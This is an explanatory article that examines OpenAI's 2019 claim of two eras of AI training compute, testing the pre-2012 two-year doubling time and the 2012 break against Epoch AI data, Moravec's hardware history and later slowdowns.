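# OpenAI's 2019 addendum on pre-2012 compute and the "two eras" of AI training

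## What did the addendum claim?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in an AI model's final training run. Researchers can often estimate it from a published paper, so it is one of the few inputs to AI progress that can be charted over a long period. OpenAI published an early and much-quoted chart of this kind in May 2018. The post, *AI and compute*, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In November 2019, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote an addendum that extended the chart back to 1959. They found that compute had doubled much more slowly before 2012, about every two years, and so they divided the history of AI training into two eras.

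### Units and growth rates

A single addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP. Training runs use so many of them that OpenAI works in a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI likens it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks, took roughly 0.005 petaflop/s-days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, quotes New York Times figures for OpenAI's language models. GPT-1 took 18 quintillion operations in 2018, or about 0.2 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) in 2026, or roughly 11 million petaflop/s-days.

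A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year has a fixed doubling time. If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at C₀ × 2^(t/T). On an ordinary chart that curve hugs the floor for a long while and then shoots up. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + (0.301 / T) × t

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. This is the equation of a straight line. On a chart whose vertical axis climbs by factors of ten, steady percentage growth is therefore straight, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. To measure T, researchers draw the best straight line through the logarithms of their data points, a procedure called a log-linear fit. If the growth rate changes, the line bends. The two-era picture amounts to the claim that the line for AI training has one large bend, around 2012.

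### The 2018 post

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote the original post, wanted the measure most likely to correlate with the power of the best models. They chose the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. They picked fifteen results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The series begins with AlexNet and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that the London laboratory DeepMind presented in late 2017.

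Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between those ends, which puts the top of the chart above 1,600 petaflop/s-days. The best-fit line had a doubling time of 3.4 months. The two figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings, which would take about five years at 3.4 months each.

The selection was looser than the phrase "largest training runs" suggests. One of the fifteen is DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. OpenAI estimated that it used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, when AlexNet had used two hundred times as much a year earlier. Amodei and Hernandez also listed several important results that had needed little compute, but left them out of the fit. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They put it at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than their figure for ResNet, an image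 network from 2015. The trend therefore describes a chosen set of results that used a lot of compute, and plenty of influential work used far less.

The post also roughly divides AI training into four periods based on hardware. OpenAI calls these eras too, but they are mostly unrelated to the addendum's two eras. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple operations at once) for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs and took between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding still more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods, including much larger batches of examples per step, let researchers spread one run over many more chips, and specialised processors such as Google's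 TPU became available. Amodei and Hernandez attributed part of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

### Two ways to estimate AlexNet

Few papers of the period stated their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out. They preferred to count operations. The calculation needs the number of add-multiply steps that the network performs on one example, and the number of examples it sees in training. Each add-multiply is two operations. A factor of three then covers the forward pass, in which the network produces an answer, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and costs about twice as much. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, went through them 90 times, and needed about 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image:

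1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI prints a slightly lower total, 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less rounded inputs, and converts it to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Where a paper gave too little detail for a count, they started from the machines. They multiplied the number of chips by the chips' rated speed and by the training time, and then by a guess at how much of the rated speed the run had really used. From their own experience they assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs), unless they knew better. AlexNet's creators reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each rated at 0.00158 petaflops:

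2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

which OpenAI, rounding along the way, gives as 0.0058. The two answers lie within a tenth of each other, and the agreement holds up reasonably well elsewhere. OpenAI's appendix works five systems both ways:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time × utilisation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
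| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is a factor of about 1.4, well within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. Some other points are less certain. For Google's neural translation system, they had chip time only for a research model, and the production model had trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, in one pass instead of ten. They multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, as the middle of the possible range of 10 to 100. This guess raises the estimate from 2.4 to 79 petaflop/s-days.

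Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated doubling time, because the series spans a factor of 300,000. If the ratio between the first and last systems were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time calculated from those two endpoints alone would still be between roughly 3.1 and 3.7 months.

### What Sastry and colleagues added

The addendum is at the bottom of the original post, which is still dated 16 May 2018. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites it as the work of Sastry, Clark, Brockman and Sutskever, dated November 2019. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites the same four names and year, and Hernandez had co-written the 2018 post. The addendum had been published by 11 November 2019, when MIT Technology Review covered it in *The computing power needed to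 train AI is now rising seven times faster* (Hao, 2019).

The new chart labels eleven older results (Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers). The earliest is the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the addendum dates to 1959. Later ones include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and several networks that read handwritten digits. The addendum left the recent end of the chart unchanged. Hao noted that the chart omitted Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar. Its newest data point was therefore about two years old when Sastry and colleagues described a modern era running "from 2012 to now".

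The addendum's central finding is that the compute used to train AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 and every 3.4 months from about 2012. Yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year, which is 12/24 in the first era and 12/3.4 in the modern one.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
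| 3.4 months | 3.5 | 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |

Over the 53 years from 1959 to 2012, doubling every two years multiplies compute by about 95 million. At the modern pace, the same increase would take seven and a half years.

The "seven times faster" in Hao's headline comes from dividing the earlier era's doubling time of 24 months by the modern era's 3.4 months, which gives about 7. Compute in the modern era doubles seven times as often, so its line on the logarithmic chart is seven times as steep, but the amount of compute is not seven times larger. If two series start at the same level and grow at these rates, the faster one is about eight times as large as the slower one after one year and about 36,000 times as large after five.

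The number seven also depends on the doubling time used for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some people put it at 18 months, and the 2018 post at first used that figure. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the post's original doubling times of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law, as does Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report published the day after the post. OpenAI later changed the figures to 3.4 months and two years. Those original figures would have made the growth in AI training compute about five times faster than Moore's law.

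### Moore's law, AI winters and a tentative cause

Sastry and colleagues also said that first-era results roughly track Moore's law, and the chart labels the older line with that name. If training compute grows only as fast as chips improve, researchers are doing about what they did before on newer machines. Faster growth has to come from more chips, longer runs or better use of the hardware. By OpenAI's figures, a two-year doubling would have given a 7-fold rise over the period in which the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about 43,000 from sources other than Moore's law.

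In the addendum's data, AI winters (periods of reduced funding and interest in the field) and booms both seem to have had only a small effect on training compute. A footnote narrows this conclusion considerably. The series covers systems that learn from data, so it leaves out expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, which drew substantial investment during the first era. The chart therefore could not have shown a boom or bust in that kind of AI.

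OpenAI says the pace probably changed because of limits on how much compute those results could use and how willing people were to spend on scaling up. The two are hard to separate. Hernandez and Brown observe that a researcher with a fixed amount of time faces both a financial question, how many GPUs are available, and a scientific one, how many of them can usefully work on the same problem. They therefore split the 2012–2018 growth into two components, Moore's law and the combined effect of spending and parallelism.

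Sastry and colleagues hedged most of this. They wrote that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone. They were very uncertain about the future but saw many reasons why the rapid growth could continue, so they suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research. Growth did continue, but at a lower rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a later analysis with far more data, finds the most support for a slowdown to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

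The addendum's most specific caution is that its estimates for results before 2012 are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, whereas the 2018 post's were meant to be within a factor of two to three. OpenAI's researchers rebuilt the early models in code where they could and used a program to count the operations, but computer designs had varied a great deal over the decades, and many papers left out details of the machines.

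## Did training compute really double every two years before 2012?

### Eleven results in 53 years

The two-year doubling time comes from the eleven older results on OpenAI's chart, ten of which fall in the last 25 years of a 53-year era. The exception is the perceptron, which adjusted its settings after each wrong answer until it could sort simple patterns. Next came NETtalk (1987), for pronunciation, ALVINN, for driving, and version 2.1 of TD-Gammon, for backgammon. "RNN for Speech" was a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment of a recording to the next. "BiLSTM for Speech" used a later recurrent design that processed the recording in both directions. LeNet-5 read handwritten digits. "Deep Belief Nets and layer-wise pretraining" was work from about 2006 that trained networks one layer at a time, and "Evolving LSTMs" was a search, modelled on natural selection, for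 better recurrent networks. The last two date from about 2010 to 2012. One was a plain multilayer network that broke the record on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The other reached human performance on MNIST and on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

The chart has no point between the perceptron in 1959 and NETtalk in 1987, a gap that includes the AI winter of the 1970s. It therefore provides no evidence of how that winter affected training compute, although OpenAI concluded that winters had little effect. The chart covers the downturn of the late 1980s and early 1990s better, since NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon all date from around then, and training compute seems to have risen quickly in those years. But that downturn hit expert systems hardest, and the chart excludes them by design.

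An AI winter would be hard to detect even with more data points. If compute normally doubles every two years, a complete halt of ten years would leave the next system five doublings, or 32 times, below the trend. OpenAI allowed for a tenfold error in its early estimates, so that system would be only about three times further from the trend line than an ordinary error could put it. A shorter or milder pause would be indistinguishable from estimation error.

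### What a tenfold error does

Errors of that size do much less harm to the average over the whole era. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, and 53 years at two years each hold 26.5. If the perceptron really used ten times less compute than OpenAI thought, the era had 3.3 more doublings. If it used ten times more, the era had 3.3 fewer:

53 / (26.5 + 3.3) ≈ 1.8 years

53 / (26.5 − 3.3) ≈ 2.3 years

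If the last point were also wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 years. These calculations use only the first and last points. A log-linear fit to all eleven results would change in much the same way, because the perceptron is the only point in the first half of the era and largely determines the slope. It is therefore important to know which perceptron OpenAI meant.

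### Two perceptrons

According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory first ran the perceptron as a program in 1957, on an IBM 704 computer, and fed it punch cards with marks on the left or the right. Epoch AI's table of notable AI systems lists a 1957 perceptron under the name Mark I, with 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP, and another from the same laboratory in 1960, with 7.2 × 10^8. The second figure is about a thousand times the first, an increase that would take twenty years at one doubling every two years.

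OpenAI's date of 1959 matches neither entry, and the addendum prints no number for its perceptron. The lowest mark on the chart's scale is 10^-14 petaflop/s-days, or about 860,000 FLOP, which suggests an estimate closer to the 1957 figure. Epoch AI's numbers give these doubling times:

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron (1957) | NETtalk (1987) | 41,000-fold | 2.0 years |
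| Perceptron (1960) | NETtalk (1987) | 39-fold | 5.1 years |
| NETtalk (1987) | AlexNet (2012) | 17 million-fold | 1.1 years (about 13 months) |
| Mark I perceptron (1957) | AlexNet (2012) | 680 billion-fold | 1.4 years |
| Perceptron (1960) | AlexNet (2012) | 650 million-fold | 1.8 years |

Compute doubled every two years from the Mark I to NETtalk, as OpenAI found, but it barely grew for a generation if the 1960 machine is the starting point. In both cases, growth sped up after 1987, long before AlexNet.

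The case for the 1960 figure is that the original post was meant to follow results that "used a lot of compute for their time", which the Mark I did not. Epoch AI estimates that two systems from 1959 used hundreds of times more compute than the Mark I: Arthur Samuel's checkers program, at 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP, and Pandemonium, a pattern recogniser that worked on Morse code, at 6.0 × 10^8. ADALINE, a single-layer network from Stanford, came three months after the 1960 perceptron but took only 6,600 FLOP, about a hundred thousand times less. The starting point of a trend drawn from this period can therefore move by several orders of magnitude, depending on whether the trend follows the largest runs or the most famous ones.

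No system with an estimate in Epoch AI's table passes the 1960 perceptron until NETtalk. Ten come in between, and the nearest is the 1986 work on back-propagation, the standard method for training multilayer networks, at 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP. In a complete table, this would be strong evidence of a 27-year standstill among the largest runs. The table is far from complete:

| Decade | Systems listed | With a compute estimate | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
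|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 9 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^8 (Pandemonium) |
| 1960s | 10 | 6 | 7.2 × 10^8 (perceptron) |
| 1970s | 2 | 1 | 5.2 × 10^6 (Cognitron) |
| 1980s | 20 | 12 | 1.5 × 10^12 (Zip CNN, a digit reader) |

Another ten systems between the 1960 perceptron and NETtalk have no estimate, and any of them could have used more compute. Epoch AI's *AI Models* also describes the collection as non-exhaustive. The 1970s are nearly empty, perhaps because few people were training learning systems during the AI winter, or perhaps because archives are poor. Sevilla and colleagues expect little-cited papers from many decades ago to be harder to find than recent ones.

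A doubling time calculated from two points is sensitive to errors in either one. If the 1960 estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time changes from 5.1 years to either 3.2 or about 14. Errors of this size are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, and for some older models counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones. Epoch AI also revises old entries. Chism, in *Reproducing Rise of AI over 8 decades plot*, used a 2023 copy of the data in which NETtalk took 81 billion FLOP, about three times the present 28 billion. With the older number, compute doubled every 4.0 years between the 1960 perceptron and NETtalk.

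The doubling time after 1987 also depends on the endpoint. Measured from NETtalk, it is about 21 months to LeNet-5 in 1998, about 17 months to a Stanford network trained on GPUs in 2009, and about 9 months to SB-LM, a 2007 language model that already exceeded AlexNet's compute. All three are shorter than two years, so it is more certain that growth sped up after 1987 than exactly how fast it became.

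### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

A footnote in the addendum recommends a history that is hard to reconcile with steady growth, found in the "False Start" section of roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). According to Moravec, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). It then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

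Moravec's explanation is mostly about money. In the 1950s there were only a few AI centres, but they had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US government gave the field moderate funding, enough for medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars each and by then ran at about the same speed. Support for military-related research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s laboratories used PDP-10 computers, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and many bought a Vax, which cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. A typical workstation of the mid-1980s offered the same speed for about $10,000, and by 1990 a personal computer offered it for $1,000.

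AI researchers thus used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In *The big freeze*, a chart from the book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) calls this dilution, because the field spread less money over more and cheaper machines, which used up the gains in efficiency. Habit also played a part, as did a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

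Chess was the main visible exception. It brought computer companies so much publicity that they lent their best machines and engineers, and leading programs ran on supercomputers or purpose-built hardware. Moravec rates Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, compared with a few hundred for mainstream AI programs. But Deep Blue would hardly show on a chart of training compute, because it used its speed to search through positions during a game. Epoch AI lists it without an estimate of training compute.

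If Moravec is right, the AI winters mattered more than OpenAI thought, because a shortage of money kept AI programs from speeding up as other users' computers did. The effect would still be hard to spot on a chart of AI programs alone, since their speeds were flat in good years as well as bad. The chart would need a second line showing the speeds AI researchers could have had.

Epoch AI's estimates fit this account fairly well if the 1960 perceptron is the starting point. The largest known training runs hardly grew until the mid-1980s and then doubled in size roughly every year, though this growth began a few years before Moravec's date of 1990. Moravec looked at the speed of computers and Epoch AI at the size of training runs, so their agreement is some evidence for the account. Faster improvement in hardware may also explain part of the later growth. Moravec estimates that computer performance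 doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

### Speed is only one part of training compute

Soon after Moravec's argument appeared, Robin Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) whether the 1 MIPS figure described the typical researcher's computer or the best one that any AI researcher could use. If it was the best, Moravec had to show what the maximum had been between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson recalled that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

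Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that the Connection Machine had disappointed in practice. In 1992, he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a model with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He added that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

But the same reply contains the best argument against reading the freeze as a halt in training compute. Moravec mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks over the holidays, and said that many others had done the same. Two dozen machines working for two weeks perform about 8,000 times as many operations as one machine does in an hour. A chart of the largest runs should include such projects, which can't be inferred from the speed of a single computer.

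Longer runs alone could have produced the addendum's trend up to 1987. If every machine had run at 1 MIPS and carried out one arithmetic operation per instruction, which overstates the speed of the early computers, the Mark I perceptron would have trained in under a second, the 1960 perceptron in 12 minutes and NETtalk in about 8 hours. The 41,000-fold increase between the Mark I and NETtalk would then have required only longer runs, not faster computers. In that case training compute did double every two years, but its match with Moore's law was a coincidence, because better chips contributed nothing to it. Researchers could not have repeated the increase this way, because another 41,000-fold increase from longer runs alone would have taken about 36 years of computing on one machine.

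A larger sample also supports OpenAI's two-year figure. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 19 systems from before 2010 and found a doubling time of about 21 months, or about 20 months for the ten that set a record for compute. This is good evidence for the long-run average but much weaker evidence that growth was steady, because their data are also thin in the 1970s and a straight-line fit gives an average slope even when growth is uneven. Using only the 1960 perceptron and AlexNet as endpoints also gives a doubling time of about 21 months, even though 24 of the 29 doublings between them came after 1987.

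## Did a new era begin in 2012?

### The same test with 123 systems

OpenAI based its modern era on fifteen systems and its first era on eleven. Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable for having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important gain in performance or use in a notable setting. They used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They left out five systems that used far less compute than others of about the same date.

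They then made log-linear fits, as OpenAI had. To find out how much each slope depended on the particular systems in the sample, they drew 1,000 random samples from their own data, multiplied every estimate by a random factor between a half and two, and fitted the line again each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval in the last column:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
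|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |

The intervals for the early and late periods are far apart, so the bend is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. However, it is about half as sharp as OpenAI thought, since compute doubled between three and four times as often after the break, rather than seven times. The check is also not fully independent, because Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's methods to estimate compute where papers did not state it.

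They found that the slope changes at the break but the level of compute doesn't jump. The slopes barely depend on whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012, so they can't be used to date the break to within a couple of years.

### The case for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the era, mainly because of what researchers were already doing before AlexNet. AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and beat older techniques by a wide margin, but each of these had precedents. Some models of the early 2000s were at least as large, and some networks of 2010 were about as deep. Researchers had described using GPUs for large-scale machine learning in 2005 and had trained image networks on them by 2006. In 2010, neural networks substantially improved results on the MNIST digits and beat all competitors on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal. In speech recognition, the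 view that deep learning would bring major advances became dominant between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition in September 2012.

Most of this evidence is about methods, and a new method does not necessarily change how much compute people use. Epoch AI's table of notable systems provides some evidence about compute. A neural language model from the University of Montreal took 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP to train in 2000, and no neural network with an estimate passes it until September 2010, when a language model from Johns Hopkins University took 5.4 × 10^16. Two years later, AlexNet used nearly nine times as much as the Johns Hopkins model. The compute used to train the largest neural networks therefore seems not to have grown for a decade, then to have started growing quickly around 2010. Many entries from that decade have no estimate, so the apparent lack of growth may be partly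 due to missing data.

Another 2012 network in the table, a July system that learned to recognise visual features without labelled examples, used more compute than AlexNet (6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, compared with 4.7 × 10^17). The year 2012 is a convenient marker because AlexNet persuaded so many people, but the growth in compute had probably begun by then.

### Google's language models of 2007

SB-LM, a 2007 language model, is a harder case for any start date because it used more compute than AlexNet. Epoch AI puts it at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 processors, about three times AlexNet's total. A companion model, KN-LM, used 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP on 400 processors.

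Both were n-gram models that Google built for machine translation. An n-gram model is essentially a very large table of how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of text. To estimate how likely a word is to come next, the program looks up how often that word has followed the preceding few. If the full sequence isn't in the table, the program tries a shorter one and applies a fixed discount. Google's engineers called this rule "stupid backoff" (SB). KN stands for Kneser–Ney, an older and more elaborate way of handling missing sequences.

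These models learned from data, so they meet the addendum's broad criterion. But they contained no neural network, and building them meant counting and sorting words, which takes very little arithmetic, instead of repeatedly adjusting weights. The estimate of 1.4 × 10^18 operations is about what 1,500 processors would do in a day at ten billion operations per second each, so it probably reflects the machines' rated speed and running time more than the arithmetic they did.

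SB-LM therefore belongs on a chart of how much computing power anyone would devote to a single learning system, but not on a chart of neural networks. It shows that a large company could use more compute than AlexNet did, five years before AlexNet. That supports OpenAI's suggestion that the methods of the time, as well as money, limited training compute. Including SB-LM would also move the start of growth later, because no system with an estimate in the table exceeds it until January 2013, when a Google neural language model used 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

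### Did OpenAI's choice of systems create the bend?

OpenAI picked its post-2012 systems partly because they used a lot of compute for their time, while its older systems were mostly well-known results. This difference raises the recent points relative to the older ones. By itself, it would produce a jump at the 2012 boundary, with the same slope on either side. It could steepen the modern line only if the selection became stricter over time.

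The cleanest test is to select systems by the same rule throughout, as Sevilla and colleagues did by taking those that set a record for compute. The doubling time for these systems fell from about 20 months up to 2009 to 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 (seven systems). The samples are tiny, but the intervals, 14.4 to 30.4 months and 3.1 to 11.9 months, do not overlap. The faster growth also appears within separate fields, with doubling times of 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 months for language from 2009 to 2022. Only games show no consistent trend. The acceleration is therefore not a product of OpenAI's selection of systems, though that selection may have exaggerated it.

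AlphaGo Zero, at the end of OpenAI's series, used far more compute than almost anything else of its day. Epoch AI estimates that Neural Architecture Search, from November 2016, used 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. A line drawn from AlexNet to that system, rather than to AlphaGo Zero, gives a doubling time of 4.0 months.

### A third era?

Sevilla and colleagues find almost the same doubling time as OpenAI for the years that OpenAI studied. Across their 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. That interval includes the 5.7 months they found for the whole decade, so five years of data were not enough to rule out the slower pace.

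They offer two explanations for the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months. Growth may simply have slowed after 2017. Or OpenAI may have mixed two trends, because in late 2015 a few companies began to train models far larger than everyone else's, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues call this the Large-Scale Era, and their fits look like this:

| Systems | Doubling time to December 2017 (months) | Doubling time from December 2017 to February 2022 (months) |
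|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Large-scale (from late 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 |

In the first row, compute doubled faster than every 5.7 months in both halves, but the average for the whole period is 5.7 months because the level fell between them. The first half's fitted line for all systems ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second half's starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. A burst of exceptionally large projects in 2016 and 2017 would produce such a drop, but a slowdown alone would not.

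Sevilla and colleagues favour the two-trend explanation. They argue that it fits developments after 2017 better and that the large models reflected a drastic change in funding. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and AlphaStar, two years later, at $12 million. The slower growth of the large models might be noise, or it might come from the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building big computing clusters, limited budgets or unpublished models.

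They are not confident that the large models form a separate category, with good reason. They first picked the large models by eye and then looked for a statistical cut-off that reproduced the choice. Other cut-offs changed the slopes only a little, which suggests the slopes are reliable but doesn't show that the category is real. A cut-off can separate the largest systems in any group, whether or not they differ in kind from the rest.

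The supposed trends were also converging. In 2016 the fitted line for large models was about 1,300 times above the line for regular ones, but by 2022 it was only about 30 times above. If both trends had continued, they would have met within about five years. The large models therefore look more like a temporary spike than the start of a lasting third era.

### The slowdown after 2017

The spike also affects the growth measured after it. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the 3.4-month doubling trend would have required training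 a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

OpenAI's trend had clearly failed as a forecast. But the stall was less complete than it looks, because Lyzhov's period starts just after AlphaGo Zero, an outlier. Measuring from that outlier makes later growth look too slow, just as ending OpenAI's series with it made earlier growth look too fast.

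Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which built on the 2022 dataset and had three times as many estimates, leaves out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because, unusually, most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. It also drops the old category of large-scale models and defines the frontier as the ten largest models at any given time. Compute at this frontier grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend line with a bend around 2018 fits the data much better. After the bend, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months. Including the two AlphaGo programs lowers that growth to 3.3-fold a year, a doubling about every seven months. The date of the bend is uncertain by a year or more either way.

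Epoch AI's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang", meaning that from 2010 to 2018 researchers ran smaller experiments than the available hardware allowed. When they discovered that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to obtain. If this is right, much of the growth behind OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was one-off catching up. The apparent standstill in neural networks from 2000 to 2010 fits the idea, since chips kept improving in that decade. However, Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation and has no direct measurement of how much hardware was unused.

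The slower rate has been a much better forecast. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, fourfold yearly growth predicts that training the largest model would take about 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 by that December, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that those models took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Doubling every 3.4 months would have put GPT-4 at about 3 × 10^26, about 14 times too high.

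### Could growth have accelerated smoothly?

A bend assumes two steady rates with a fairly sudden change between them. Epoch AI also suggests that growth may have been speeding up gradually over the long run. In that case, any date for a boundary, including Moravec's 1990, would be somewhat arbitrary. The faster growth after 1987 in Epoch AI's own table is some evidence for gradual acceleration.

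The data since 2010 give little support to the idea of gradual acceleration. Epoch AI compared the fit of a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, with that of steady exponential growth, using a score that penalises needless complexity. For notable models, the hyperbolic curve scored better in 24% of random resamples. For frontier models it never did, because their growth had slowed. Gradual acceleration could still describe the decades up to about 2018, but Epoch AI's tests did not cover the years before 2010.

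### From AlexNet to Grok 4

A calculation over a longer stretch shows how far each of the addendum's rates is from what happened. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025, took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train. AlexNet dates from 30 September 2012, so the gap is about 153 months. Starting from AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, the addendum's two rates give these predictions:

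| Doubling time | Doublings in 153 months | Predicted compute in July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 45 | 2 × 10^31 | about 35,000 times too high |
| 24 months | 6.4 | 4 × 10^19 | about 13 million times too low |

The actual increase was about a billionfold, or 30 doublings, one every 5.1 months on average. A tenfold error in the Grok 4 estimate would change this only to 4.6 or 5.8 months. The addendum was right that the change was lasting, because growth in compute never returned to the pace of Moore's law, but growth did slow. If AlphaGo Zero counts as the turning point, 18 of the 30 doublings came in the five years that OpenAI had studied, and the other 12 took nearly eight years, or about eight months each.

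### The trend in 2026

Compute for the largest training runs appears to have grown more slowly of late, although the estimates have become less reliable. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP, is about twice the estimate for Grok 4. If compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026.

Several Epoch AI analyses give reasons to expect a slowdown. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power behind frontier training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips. For total training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, runs must therefore also keep getting longer, and Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that bigger projects take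 longer to plan and build, and that investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps.

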